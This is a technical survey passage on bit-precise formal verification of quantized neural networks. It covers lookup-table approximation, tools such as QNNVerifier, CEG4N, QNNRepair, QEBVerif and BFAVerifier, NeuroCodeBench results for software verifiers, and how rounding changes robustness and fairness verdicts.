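Much smaller tables can achieve the same accuracy. If the program picks the nearest sample, u is at most half a gap away from it, and 501 samples are enough for the sigmoid function. The table can also cover a shorter interval, because the function is within 0.007 of its limits at −5 and 5. A table from −5 to 5 needs 251 samples, or 126 with the nearest-sample rule.

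A table introduces no error if the device uses the same table and selects entries the same way. It also matches a device that computes the function differently if the table has an entry for every representable input and each entry equals the device's output. For 8-bit inputs, this takes 256 entries.

In all other cases the table is an approximation, and the verdict can be wrong in either direction. Sena and colleagues checked their counterexamples by running them through the network without tables. This test exposes false alarms, but it cannot detect violations that the verifier missed because of the table. In their experiments, a finer table changed one verdict from violated to safe.

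The recommended error for a lookup table is much smaller than one step of the number format. QNNVerifier includes tables for sigmoid and tanh with an error of at most 0.002. This limit is about half a step with 8 fractional bits, but about 131 steps with 16.

A safety margin in the assertion can compensate for the table's error. In a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons and two outputs, y₁ and y₂, the table can change y₂ − y₁ by at most ε times the sum of all |w₂ⱼ − w₁ⱼ|, where w₁ⱼ and w₂ⱼ are the weights the two outputs give hidden neuron j. With ten hidden neurons, an average absolute weight difference of 3 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.3. Ignoring rounding, a proof that y₂ exceeds y₁ by more than 0.3 with the table therefore shows that y₂ is also larger with the exact sigmoid. With more layers, the errors pass through more weights, and the margin usually has to be larger.

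### The scope of the tool

QNNVerifier automatically converts the network to C, inserts ranges and tables, and calls ESBMC. The user still has to write the property and choose the number format. The tool also supports ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

Sena and colleagues state that their method also handles convolutional, recurrent and graph networks. Sena's master's dissertation, *Automated Verification and Refutation of Quantized Neural Networks* (2021), has much of the same text but claims support only for feed-forward networks. The experiments in both works use feed-forward networks.

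The code is on Zenodo, a research data archive, along with annotated C files for 8-bit, 16-bit and 32-bit versions of the test networks. ESBMC is a separate program, and Song and colleagues expect QNNVerifier to benefit from improvements to ESBMC and its solvers.

### Choosing bit widths with CEG4N

QNNVerifier checks a number format that the user has already chosen. Matos, Bessa and colleagues (2022), in *CEG4N*, automate the choice and allow a different number of bits for each layer. Their tool repeats three steps:

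1. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and combines candidate solutions, looks for the smallest total number of bits with which the quantized network agrees with the original on a set of example inputs.
2. ESBMC checks whether the two networks also choose the same class throughout certain regions around selected inputs.
3. If ESBMC finds a disagreement, that input joins the examples and the search starts again.

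Each layer can have from 2 to 52 bits, which gives a seven-layer network about 900 billion combinations. If the networks still disagree when every layer has 52 bits, CEG4N stops and reports failure.

CEG4N quantizes only weights and biases. It rounds each one to an integer and multiplies it by a scale to recover an approximate real value. The C programs for both networks then compute in 64-bit floating point. A successful check therefore shows that rounding the weights preserves the class, but it doesn't cover the rounding and overflow of an integer layer.

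In the experiments, Matos and colleagues used one region for each class in most cases. The results for the smaller networks were:

| Network | Bits per layer | Original accuracy | Quantized accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, 3 hidden neurons | 4, 3 | 93.33% | 83.33% |
| Seeds, 2 hidden neurons | 4, 3 | 88.09% | 85.71% |
| Seeds, 15 hidden neurons | 4, 2 | 90.04% | 85.71% |
| MNIST, 10 hidden neurons | 4, 3 | 91.98% | 86.70% |
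| MNIST, 25 hidden neurons | 3, 3 | 93.68% | 92.57% |

Iris and Seeds are small data sets of flower and grain measurements. The Iris network lost ten percentage points of accuracy even though ESBMC had proved it equivalent to the original. The proof covered only the regions around three flowers, but accuracy also depends on inputs outside them. More or larger regions would give a stronger guarantee but take longer to check. For MNIST, the check finished when at most 10 pixels could change and timed out when all 784 could.

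Every successful run, including those on five aircraft collision-avoidance networks, needed only one iteration because the genetic algorithm's first proposal passed. The experiments therefore don't show whether counterexamples lead to better choices.

### Adjusting weights with QNNRepair

If quantization has damaged a network, another option is to change some of its weights. *QNNRepair* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2023) starts from the original network, its quantized version and a set of images. An image is a failing test if the two networks classify it differently, and a passing test otherwise.

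The tool first looks for the neurons most likely to be responsible. For each neuron, it counts how often the neuron is active in one network but not the other, separately for failing and passing tests. It then ranks the neurons by applying formulas from software debugging to these counts. The formulas give a high score to a neuron that differs between the networks mainly in failing tests, just as they would to a line of code that runs mainly when a program fails.

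An integer-programming solver then looks for the smallest weight changes that make the neuron active or inactive, as it is in the original network. For example, a quantized neuron with weights 1 and −2 and inputs 1 and 0.6 has the sum 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so it is inactive. If it is active in the original network, increasing each weight by slightly more than 0.125 is enough to correct it. With weights of 1.13 and −1.87, the sum is 1.13 − 1.122 = 0.008. The published constraints do not require the new weights to be values that the 8-bit format can store, so rounding them afterwards could undo such a small correction.

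The largest improvement was on MobileNetV2, an image classifier for phones. Quantization had reduced its accuracy from 71.80% to 65.86%, and adjusting ten neurons in the last layer raised it to 70.77%. But adjusting ten randomly chosen neurons raised it to 70.75%, so the ranking contributed almost nothing in this case.

On four networks trained on CIFAR-10, quantization had reduced accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points, which left little to repair. The best repair settings improved three of them slightly, but a poor setting could reduce accuracy much more than quantization had. In one network, adjusting five neurons of the last layer lowered accuracy from 78.57% to 69.04%. Song and colleagues judge a repair by its accuracy on test images and prove nothing about other inputs, so a repaired network still needs verification.

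## How well software verifiers handle network code

Sena and colleagues tested their method on two small classifiers and a set of aircraft networks. Once they had found the best settings, ESBMC reached a verdict on every query at 8, 16 and 32 bits. But nobody knew the correct answers in advance, so the experiments measure speed better than reliability. A later benchmark, NeuroCodeBench, consists of C programs with known answers. General-purpose software verifiers solved few of them, and more than a fifth of their verdicts were wrong.

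### The test networks

The first classifier identifies the species of an iris from four measurements of the flower. It has layers of 4, 7 and 3 neurons with tanh activations. Sena and colleagues took a typical flower of each of three species and drew nine boxes around it, with sides from 1% to 50% of each measurement's range. This gives 27 properties, each requiring the network to predict the right species throughout one box.

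The second classifier recognizes vowels in 5-by-5-pixel images and has layers of 25, 10, 4 and 5 neurons with sigmoid activations. Five boxes, with sides from 10 to 120 shades of grey, surround the clean image of each vowel and give another 25 properties.

Testing these 52 properties at 8, 16 and 32 bits takes 156 queries. The machine had 128 GB of memory, and there was no time limit. The "timeouts" in the paper are runs that needed too much memory.

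The third benchmark, ACAS Xu, is the set of 45 collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied. The standard networks have 300 hidden neurons in total, although Song and colleagues describe them as having six layers of 300 neurons each. Sena and colleagues checked one property of each network, only at 32 bits.

### Which techniques help

Sena and colleagues changed one setting at a time to measure the effect of each technique. Without expression simplification, every query ran out of memory. Simplification also makes the order of additions in the C code unimportant, because ESBMC rearranges the sums itself. Programs with linear and balanced sums took similar times and gave the same verdicts, except for one program with balanced sums that ran out of memory.

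Adding Frama-C's ranges made some proofs up to two orders of magnitude faster but did not speed up the search for violations. This may be because a proof must rule out every permitted input as a counterexample, and the ranges do some of that in advance. ESBMC's own interval analysis had almost no effect. Slicing helped slightly, mainly on short runs, and incremental solving did not help.

The resolution of the lookup tables for tanh and sigmoid mattered much more. Sena and colleagues tabulated both functions from −6 to 6 in steps of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The verdicts on the 156 queries were:

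| Step | Property holds | Property violated | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93 | 63 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 94 | 62 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 90 | 0 | 66 |

The one verdict that changed between the first two resolutions was on the vowel network. With the finest table, ESBMC still proved most of the properties that hold but found none of the violations. Sena and colleagues therefore used steps of 0.01 for their other experiments with these two networks. (Their discussion of limitations gives three decimal places instead, which does not fit these results.)

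### The effect of bit width

The number of properties that hold changes with the word length:

| | 8 bits | 16 bits | 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, of 27 | 23 | 24 | 25 |
| Vowels, of 25 | 10 | 6 | 6 |

The vowel network appears more robust at 8 bits, probably because small changes to a pixel disappear when the program converts the pixel to a coarse format. Sena and colleagues also tested the widths in between and narrower ones, down to 6 bits for Iris and 7 for the vowels. Across all widths, ten Iris properties and seven vowel properties changed between safe and violated. Most changes occurred below 12 bits for Iris and below 14 for the vowels.

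One exception is the largest box around the setosa flower, where the property fails at every width from 8 to 31 bits but holds at 32. Running the 31-bit counterexample through the 32-bit program would be a quick check. If it still causes a violation, the 32-bit verdict is wrong.

The 6-bit Iris results also look suspicious. The integer part takes all six bits, leaving none for the fraction. If the conversion truncates, every input below 1 becomes 0, so the network gives the same output for almost all flowers. It cannot predict three different species, yet ESBMC reported all 27 properties as safe. Sena and colleagues attribute this to the coarse arithmetic. Another possible cause is that Frama-C's ranges contradicted the truncated values, since contradictory assumptions make every assertion pass.

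There is a similar doubt about the 8-bit vowel network. It needs seven integer bits, but Sena and colleagues give ⟨4, 4⟩ as an example of its format.

Solving times rose with the number of bits up to about 15 and then showed no general trend. For some properties, bit width made almost no difference. Sena and colleagues suspect that the size of the input region and the number of active neurons matter more.

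### Comparison with two real-valued verifiers

Sena and colleagues compared ESBMC with the real-valued verifiers Marabou and Neurify on the 45 ACAS Xu networks. ESBMC and Neurify proved the property for all 45, while Marabou timed out on 13. Neurify was faster than ESBMC on most networks when it could use up to 22 processors. When both ran on a single thread, ESBMC was faster on 24 of the 45.

However, the tools proved different things. ESBMC analysed a version with 28 integer bits and 4 fractional bits, so every weight is a multiple of 1/16. If the conversion truncates, a weight of 0.05 becomes 0. The low precision may have made the formulas easier to solve, but it may also have changed the network's advice considerably. Before relying on the proofs, a user would have to check that this version still avoids collisions.

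Sena and colleagues acknowledge that their two classifiers are small and that lookup tables can cause wrong verdicts. They write that they could not compare their method with other tools for quantized networks because those tools lacked reliable public code.

### Programs with known answers

Manino, Menezes and colleagues (2023), in *NeuroCodeBench*, collected 607 properties of C programs, ranging from single mathematical functions to complete networks. They ran six leading software verifiers, and all six gave many wrong verdicts. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, expanded the collection to 912 programs with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. In this version, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, 450 programs satisfy their property and 462 violate it. They established the answers in several ways:

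- **Exhaustive testing.** For mathematical functions, activation functions and networks with one input, they tried every relevant 32-bit floating-point number. This reveals violations that real arithmetic hides. For example, x / (1 + |x|) never decreases over the real numbers, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 just above x = 15.
- **Construction from logic.** Some networks encode a propositional formula, and the property fails exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The researchers built each formula either around a chosen solution or from a contradiction, so they knew which case applied.
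- **Construction with a limited slope.** In other networks, the output cannot change by more than the distance between two inputs. This gives thresholds that the output cannot exceed. For the violated properties, 10 million random inputs showed which outputs the network can reach.
- **Results from another competition.** They translated 331 problems from VNN-COMP, a competition for real-valued verifiers, into C. For the violated properties, they ran the known counterexamples on the C code and dropped two properties whose violations they could not reproduce. The 125 properties labelled as safe rely on the real-valued verifiers, so rounding in the C code could make some of these labels wrong.

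### Results of eight verifiers

Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per program:

| Verifier | Correct | Wrong proofs | False alarms | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| CPAchecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 0 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
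| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

On average, a verifier gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%. Of the 1,018 verdicts given, 225 (22%) were wrong. Almost all the wrong verdicts arrived within a few seconds, while correct ones took up to the full 15 minutes. Among the tools that made no mistakes, ESBMC gave the most correct verdicts. Manino and colleagues help develop ESBMC, but they used its unmodified competition version.

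The tools did best on small pieces of a network:

| Category | Programs | Correct, average | Wrong, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 16% | 14% |
| Networks with a limited slope | 108 | 9.8% | 0% |
| Networks that encode formulas | 96 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Networks that approximate a polynomial | 96 | 6.6% | 0% |
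| Error-correcting networks | 80 | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Control networks from VNN-COMP | 296 | 3% | 0% |
| Probability networks from VNN-COMP | 35 | 0% | 0% |

Size is one reason for the failures. On the networks with a limited slope, ESBMC solved 16 of 108 problems. Ten of these were on the smallest networks, which have four neurons per layer. On the larger ones, it found a few violations but proved nothing. It solved none of the 331 VNN-COMP problems, whose networks have 64 to 512 neurons.

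Mathematical functions such as the exponential and the square root are another reason. A C program calls them from a library whose code the verifier often doesn't have. CBMC lets many of these functions return any number, or any number within a plausible range, so it can report violations that no real library would produce.

Manino and colleagues therefore added the source code of MUSL, an existing mathematical library, to each program and repeated the experiment. CBMC's false alarms fell from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5, with little change in their correct verdicts. But CPAchecker, which had made no mistakes before, raised 17 false alarms. PeSCo's wrong verdicts rose from 10 to 45, and 2LS, DIVINE and UAutomizer no longer solved any program.

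### Progress since the first version

The first version of NeuroCodeBench joined the 2024 edition of SV-COMP, the main competition for software verifiers. The competition's scoring rules, as described by Beyer and Strejček (2026) in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, award 2 points for a correct proof and 1 for a correctly reported violation, but deduct 16 for a false alarm and 32 for a wrong proof. Under these rules, CBMC's verdicts in the table above would score −1,499 points and ESBMC's would score 238, assuming that every correctly reported violation passed the competition's checks.

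Tool developers could inspect the new programs before the 2024 competition, and many of the wrong verdicts disappeared. Manino and colleagues traced the change in ESBMC by running its old competition versions on the 912 programs:

| Competition year | Correct | Wrong proofs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 211 | 34 | 81 |
| 2022 | 421 | 234 | 81 |
| 2023 | 436 | 210 | 85 |
| 2024 | 162 | 0 | 0 |
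| 2025 | 231 | 10 | 0 |
| 2026 | 114 | 0 | 0 |

The high numbers of correct verdicts in 2022 and 2023 are misleading because an error in ESBMC's k-induction, a method for proving properties of loops, made it declare far too many programs safe. About half of the programs are safe, so many of these verdicts were right by chance. The error became known only after the release of NeuroCodeBench.

The 2026 competition added NeuroCodeBench 2.0. Some verifiers improved, but less than in 2024, and ESBMC solved fewer programs than in the two previous years.

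### What the results mean for integer code

NeuroCodeBench's programs compute in 32-bit floating point, so the benchmark tests integer networks only indirectly. In 2023, Manino and colleagues left quantized and binarized networks to future work, and version 2.0 does not include them either. SV-COMP's *Benchmark Verification Tasks* lists the neural-network programs under its floating-point category.

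Some of these difficulties should be smaller for integer code, because an integer layer with ReLU calls no mathematical functions and its formula does not have to encode the alignment and normalization of floating-point numbers. ESBMC's success on the fixed-point ACAS Xu networks is consistent with this, although those runs also used ranges from Frama-C and a very coarse number format. Errors in a verifier's general algorithms, such as k-induction, can affect both integer and floating-point programs. Sena and colleagues used an ESBMC version from around 2021, when the competition version still gave 115 wrong verdicts on the 912 programs. The same errors may not occur on their fixed-point programs, but they are a reason to check the results.

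The fixed-point programs of Sena and colleagues are the closest thing to an integer benchmark. Exhaustive testing could supply some of the missing answers. With six integer bits, the 8-bit Iris network has two fractional bits, so each input between 0 and 1 has five possible values, and the four inputs have 5⁴ = 625 combinations. An ordinary program could run the network on all of them and check ESBMC's 27 verdicts almost instantly. Integer networks with up to four 8-bit inputs have at most 2³² input combinations, no more than the number of bit patterns for a single 32-bit floating-point input.

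### Where wrong verdicts come from and how to catch them

Benchmark programs can contain errors before a verifier runs on them. In two programs of the first NeuroCodeBench, a number in the input condition had lost its exponent, so no input satisfied the condition and the property held trivially. One of the two programs was supposed to violate the property. The SV-COMP community found and corrected the mistake.

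The verifier's front end, which turns the program into a formula, and its library models can both misrepresent an operation. For an integer network, the library models include the fixed-point functions, which must round as the device does. The SMT solver or the SAT solver inside it can also have a bug.

Running a counterexample on the device shows whether it is a false alarm. Manino and colleagues ran counterexamples from some of CBMC's false alarms on an ordinary computer, using networks without mathematical functions, and the outputs did not violate the property. For a quantized network, the test should use the device's own software and hardware.

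Wrong proofs are harder to find because there is no counterexample to run. One precaution is to test the encoding by fixing the inputs in the formula to concrete numbers, asking the solver for the value of every neuron, and comparing these values with the device's. The tests should include both random inputs and inputs that cause rounding ties, saturation or overflow, where encodings are most likely to differ. It also helps to compare two independent encodings, as Baranowski and colleagues did with their translations to bit-vectors and real numbers, but both can contain the same mistake if they rely on the same misreading of the hardware manual.

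Many SAT solvers can record the clauses they learn on the way to an "unsatisfiable" result. A separate, much simpler program then checks that each clause follows from the earlier ones and that the last is a contradiction. A successful check shows that the original clauses are unsatisfiable, even if the solver has a bug. It does not show that they describe the network correctly, so the tests of the encoding are still necessary.

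SV-COMP applies a similar idea to whole programs. A verifier supplies a witness, a file with evidence for its verdict, and a second tool tries to confirm it. Beyer and Strejček report that the 2026 competition supported witnesses for violations but not for proofs in the floating-point category, which contains the neural networks. A proof in that category counts as correct whenever its verdict matches the expected one, even if the verifier's reasoning was faulty.

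## How often exact arithmetic changes the verdict

Bit-precise checking is slower than real-valued verification, so its value depends on how often the two give different verdicts. Verifying the real-valued network, or a version with more bits, can replace bit-precise checking only if the result carries over to the device. Giacobbe and colleagues constructed a small network for which neither result carries over, then measured how often the real-valued verdict is wrong for a digit classifier.

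### A network that fails only with two fractional bits

The small network has one input, four hidden neurons and two outputs. The lower output copies the input. The upper output ignores the input and comes from a chain of fixed steps:

h₁ = 1/2, h₂ = 3/2 × h₁, h₃ = 1 − h₂, h₄ = 3/2 × h₃, upper output = 8 × h₄

All weights and biases are multiples of 1/2, so every version of the network stores them exactly. The versions differ only in where they truncate neuron values:

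| Fractional bits | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Upper output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 → 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 → 1/2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 → 1/4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3 |
| Real numbers | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3 |

Suppose the original input is 3/2 and an attacker can change it by up to 1. The lower output then lies between 1/2 and 5/2. With one or three fractional bits, or over the real numbers, the upper output is 3 or 4, which is always larger, so the network is robust. With two fractional bits, the upper output is only 2, so the input 5/2 is a successful attack.

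The order is irregular because truncation can push the result either way. With one fractional bit, truncating h₂ makes it smaller, so subtracting it makes h₃ larger. With two bits, only h₄ loses precision. The final weight then multiplies the error by 8.

The reverse happens for the input 9/2 with changes of up to 2, where only the version with two fractional bits is robust. The correct class is the lower output, which ranges from 5/2 to 13/2. The one-bit and three-bit versions are both vulnerable, but not always to the same attack. The one-bit version misclassifies the input 7/2 because its upper output is 4, while the three-bit version, whose upper output is 3, classifies it correctly.

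Rounding to nearest instead, with ties rounded up, changes which version fails. The upper outputs are then 0, 4 and 3 for one, two and three fractional bits. The two-bit version is robust at 3/2, but the one-bit version misclassifies even the unchanged input.

### Verdicts on 244 images

For the measurements, Giacobbe and colleagues verified the real-valued version of their MNIST classifier with Reluplex and the quantized versions with their bit-vector encoding. The comparison covers the 244 of 300 test images on which no run timed out. Converted from percentages to numbers of images, the results were:

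| Bits | Both robust | Missed attack | False alarm | Both vulnerable | Real-valued verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 162 | 61 | 8 | 13 | 28.3% |
| 7 | 207 | 16 | 4 | 17 | 8.2% |
| 8 | 216 | 7 | 1 | 20 | 3.3% |
| 9 | 222 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 222 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 0.8% |

A missed attack is an image for which the real-valued network is robust but the quantized network is not. A false alarm is the opposite. Missed attacks are more dangerous than false alarms and, up to 8 bits, also more common.

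At 9 and 10 bits, the quantized and real-valued networks are each vulnerable on 21 images, so both have a robustness rate of 91.4%, but they disagree on two images. Comparing only the overall rates would hide this disagreement, which matters when proving robustness for a particular input.

Verdicts on individual images also changed irregularly with the number of bits, as in the small example. Giacobbe and colleagues found images on which the 7-bit network was robust but the 9-bit and 10-bit networks were not.

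### Vulnerable or simply misclassified

Most of the missed attacks at 6 bits are images that the 6-bit network misclassifies without any perturbation. The network classifies only 73.4% of the 244 images correctly, which leaves 65 errors. Under Giacobbe and colleagues' formal definition, a misclassified image can still be robust, but their accuracy figures indicate that they counted such images as vulnerable. Only 13 images are vulnerable in both networks, so at least 52 of the 65 errors must be among the 61 missed attacks. Running the network once on each image would reveal these errors.

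Separating the two kinds of vulnerable image gives a clearer picture:

| Bits | Misclassified | Correct but attackable | Missed by gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 65 | 9 | 3 |
| 7 | 20 | 13 | 4 |
| 8 | 19 | 8 | 2 |
| 9 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| 10 | 11 | 10 | 0 |

The last column shows how often a gradient-based search found no attack even though one existed. At 7 bits, it missed 4 of the 33 vulnerable images, or about 12%. A misclassified image needs no search, so the misses are presumably all among the 13 images that the network classifies correctly. If so, the search missed almost a third of the attacks that required one.

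Standard accuracy was a poor guide to robustness. It exceeded 90% at 7 bits and above, but the share of robust images reached 90% only at 9 bits.

### Attacks that do not transfer

Even when a real-valued network and its quantized version are both vulnerable, an attack on one may not work on the other. Giacobbe and colleagues took the attacks that Reluplex had found on the real-valued network and tried them on the quantized ones. Among the images on which both networks were vulnerable, the attack failed on 1 of 13 at 6 bits, 1 of 17 at 7, 2 of 20 at 8, and 4 of 20 at both 9 and 10 bits.

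Higher precision thus made the verdicts agree more often but the specific attacks transfer less often. One likely reason is that the 6-bit network misclassifies so many images that almost any input near them counts as an attack. Counting the false alarms, where no attack on the quantized network exists, 5 of the 21 real-valued attacks fail at 10 bits.

An attack that fails on the device does not show that the device is safe, because another attack may succeed.

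### How far the measurements generalize

These figures describe one small network from 2020. With two disagreements among 244 images, the underlying rate at 9 or 10 bits could plausibly be between 0.1% and 3%. The 56 excluded images may also differ from the rest, since hard queries are more likely to time out and may be those with a small margin between classes.

This network truncates, so each neuron can be off by almost a full step. LiteRT rounds to nearest, which limits each rounding error to half a step, so an 8-bit LiteRT model may disagree with its real-valued original less often than this 8-bit network did. Deeper networks could disagree more often because they round more times.

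*ProCerDCL* (2026) examines a related gap, between simulated and real integer arithmetic. It uses random samples to estimate a radius, meaning how far inputs can change before a model becomes unreliable. For 8-bit models in TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running networks, simulation overestimated the radius in one setting (10.6, against 9.5 for the real model) and underestimated it in another (24.4, against 26.0). The method works on deployed software, but it cannot rule out a rare attack, so it does not replace an exact comparison of verdicts.

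### Quantization and the gender gap in predicted grades

Giacobbe and colleagues also tested a fairness property, using the formula with two copies of one network. Their network predicts mathematics scores from 0 to 100 and has hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. The data set covers 1,000 students, among whom the average score is 63.63 for women and 68.73 for men. For each precision, the researchers computed the smallest bound on the difference between two students who are identical except for gender:

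| Bits | Mean test error | Bound on the gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.46 | 22 |
| 7 | 4.14 | 17 |
| 8 | 4.37 | 16 |
| 9 | 4.38 | 15 |
| 10 | 4.59 | 15 |

The gap grows by almost half from 10 bits to 6, while the test error hardly changes and is slightly lower at 6 bits. A requirement that gender never change the score by more than 16 points would hold at 8 bits and above but fail at 6 and 7. Testing average accuracy would not reveal this, because the average is a poor measure of the gap for the worst pair of students.

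Part of the increase may come from the coarse output. A signed 6-bit word has only 32 nonnegative values, so if these cover the whole scale, neighbouring scores are more than three points apart. The worst pair may also be unlikely to exist in practice, as with the gap that Baranowski and colleagues found in a smaller predictor.

### Verifying the real network with a margin

The strongest alternative to bit-precise checking is to bound the difference between the two networks and then verify the real-valued one with a safety margin. Let r and q be the outputs of the real-valued and quantized networks, and suppose that no output differs by more than e anywhere in the input region. If the correct class c leads every other class j by more than 2e in the real-valued network, it also leads in the quantized one:

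q_c − q_j ≥ (r_c − e) − (r_j + e) = r_c − r_j − 2e > 0

The same argument also applies to attacks. If class j leads class c by more than 2e at some input that the device can represent, the quantized network also misclassifies that input. The method gives no answer between these cases.

For example, in the small network, the upper output exceeds the lower one by at least 3 − 5/2 = 1/2 in real arithmetic for inputs from 1/2 to 5/2. The lower output has no error.

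- With three fractional bits, the upper output has no error either, so robustness carries over.
- With two, the upper output is 1 too low. The margin is too small, and the network is indeed vulnerable.
- With one, the upper output is 1 too high. A bound of 1 on the size of the error is again larger than the margin, although the network is robust. A bound that records the direction of the error would prove it.

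### Computing the error bound

*QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) describes a tool that computes such bounds for networks whose weights and neuron values are both quantized. A simple method would compute each network's output range separately and subtract one from the other, but this gives very wide bounds. If the real output ranges from 2 to 6 and the quantized one from 2.1 to 5.9, subtraction allows a difference of up to 3.9, even if the two never differ by more than 0.1 on the same input.

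QEBVerif instead tracks the difference itself from layer to layer. For one product, with hats marking the quantized values, the difference splits into two parts:

ŵx̂ − wx = ŵ(x̂ − x) + (ŵ − w)x

The left part carries the previous layer's error forward, and the right part adds the weight's error. With steps of 1/4, a weight of 0.3 becomes 0.25 and a neuron value of 0.6 becomes 0.5. The two parts are then −0.025 and −0.03, which together give the actual error of −0.055. After the summation, rounding to nearest adds an error of at most half a step.

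If these bounds are too wide to prove the required limit, QEBVerif encodes both networks exactly and calls an integer-programming solver. In a small example with two inputs, the largest error is 0.067. It would be 0.044 if only the weights were quantized, so a tool that ignores the rounding of neuron values would give too small a margin.

Zhang, Song and Sun test a property that covers only the output of the predicted class. To transfer a robustness proof, a user also needs bounds on the other outputs, or can instead bound the differences between outputs directly.

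### When the margin is small enough

The method works best with shallow networks, enough bits and small input regions. For MNIST images whose pixels can change by up to three shades, the average width of the error interval for the predicted class was:

| Hidden layers | Separate ranges, 8 bits | QEBVerif, 8 bits | QEBVerif, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 neurons | 7.95 | 1.02 | 3.14 |
| 3 × 100 neurons | 55.42 | 3.48 | 14.90 |
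| 4 × 1,024 neurons | 226.1 | 6.20 | 50.30 |

The correct class needs only a modest lead in a network with one hidden layer and 8 bits, but it may need a lead of tens of units in one with four large layers and 4 bits.

These widths come from the fast analysis alone. Across the ACAS Xu and MNIST tasks in the main evaluation, that analysis proved about 60% of the proposed error limits. The integer-programming step raised the share of settled tasks to 86%, and to 89% when the solver also used the bounds on hidden neurons. This step has to encode two networks instead of one, so the approach loses much of its advantage over checking the quantized network directly. It can still be useful for checking many properties in the same region, because they can all share one error bound.

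The size of the region matters even more. Debbas and colleagues compute error bounds with zonotopes, sets described by a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. The shared unknowns preserve linear relations between neurons. A more precise version adds inequalities that exclude impossible neuron values. On ten ACAS Xu networks, averaged over 6, 8 and 10 bits, the widths were:

| Radius, in steps of 1/256 | Zonotopes with inequalities | QEBVerif's fast analysis |
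|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 19 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 26 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

The new method gives much tighter bounds for small regions and looser ones for large regions. Zhang, Song and Sun tried to prove error limits between 0.05 and 0.4 on these networks, so even a bound of 1.4 is wide, and the bounds in the last three rows are useless.

The averages combine very different results, though. On one ACAS Xu network at 8 bits, the average width from QEBVerif's fast analysis rose from 0.01 at radius 3 to 209.6 at radius 26.

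Such large bounds are a poor measure of rounding error. At radius 19, the zonotope bounds changed by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, although the actual rounding errors should shrink considerably. The bounds mainly reflect how imprecisely the method approximates ReLU and the clamp over a large region. Dividing the region into smaller parts might therefore tighten the bounds, but higher precision on the device would not.

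Zhang, Song and Sun also compared error with robustness, using 30 images and a network with one hidden layer. As the radius grew from 3 to 7, the 8-bit version stayed robust and its error hardly changed. The 4-bit version became less robust and its error increased. The margin is therefore most likely to be enough for networks that quantization barely affects. It tends to fail with low precision, large regions and inputs near a class boundary, and exact arithmetic is most likely to change the verdict in those cases.

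### Faults in single bits

Some failures depend on how a device stores a network's weights, so they cannot be stated for a network on real numbers. Rowhammer, for example, is a technique that repeatedly accesses one row of a memory chip, which can flip bits in neighbouring rows. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight changes 85 (01010101) to −43 (11010101).

*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BFAVerifier, a tool that checks whether a property still holds after an attacker flips bits in a network's parameters. By default, the attacker can alter any one weight or bias. A network with 129,900 parameters of 8 bits each has more than a million possible single-bit flips, so checking a separate network for each would take far too long.

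BFAVerifier therefore checks many flips together. Flipping one bit of a 4-bit weight of −1, stored as 1111, can change it to 7, −5, −3 or −2. The tool replaces the weight with two intervals, one covering the negative values and one covering the positive value, then computes bounds on the outputs. It splits any interval that is too wide. An integer-programming solver handles the parameters that remain undecided, which makes the method complete for ReLU networks.

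BFAVerifier analyzed 165 tasks involving ACAS Xu networks, each allowing up to one, two or four flipped bits in a single parameter. Every property held before the flips. The tool found a successful attack in 133 tasks, proved 14 safe and ran out of time on 18. Yet for each property, its fast analysis proved on average that flips in at least 98% of the parameters were harmless, so protecting the rest could be enough to prevent these attacks.

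On small 8-bit MNIST networks, flipping a single bit could change the class of an unaltered image in 69 of 120 tasks. Results varied sharply between networks, from all 20 images being safe with five hidden layers of 30 neurons to none with five layers of 50. On two larger networks with layers of 100 neurons, the tool proved all 40 tasks safe.

Integer storage limits the damage a bit flip can do, since flipping the top bit changes a weight by only slightly more than the largest weight magnitude in its layer. In a 32-bit floating-point weight, flipping one exponent bit can turn 0.078125 into 1.25 × 2¹²⁴.

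BFAVerifier models the stored bits exactly but assumes that the device converts the weights back to floating point before computing, so its proofs do not cover the rounding and clamping of integer layers. A QF_BV formula could encode these integer operations and represent a bit flip by replacing a weight w with w xor m, where m is an unknown word with exactly one bit set. The weight would no longer be constant, so the solver would need a full multiplier for it instead of a few shifts and additions. Covering every weight would require either many such multipliers in one formula or a separate query for each weight.

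## Scale compared with real-valued verifiers

Bit-precise methods avoid the wrong verdicts that come from ignoring rounding, but they handle much smaller networks. The largest network checked with bit-vectors has about two thousand neurons, while real-valued verifiers can handle more than a million. Rounding causes part of this gap, and differences in solvers, hardware and test problems cause the rest.

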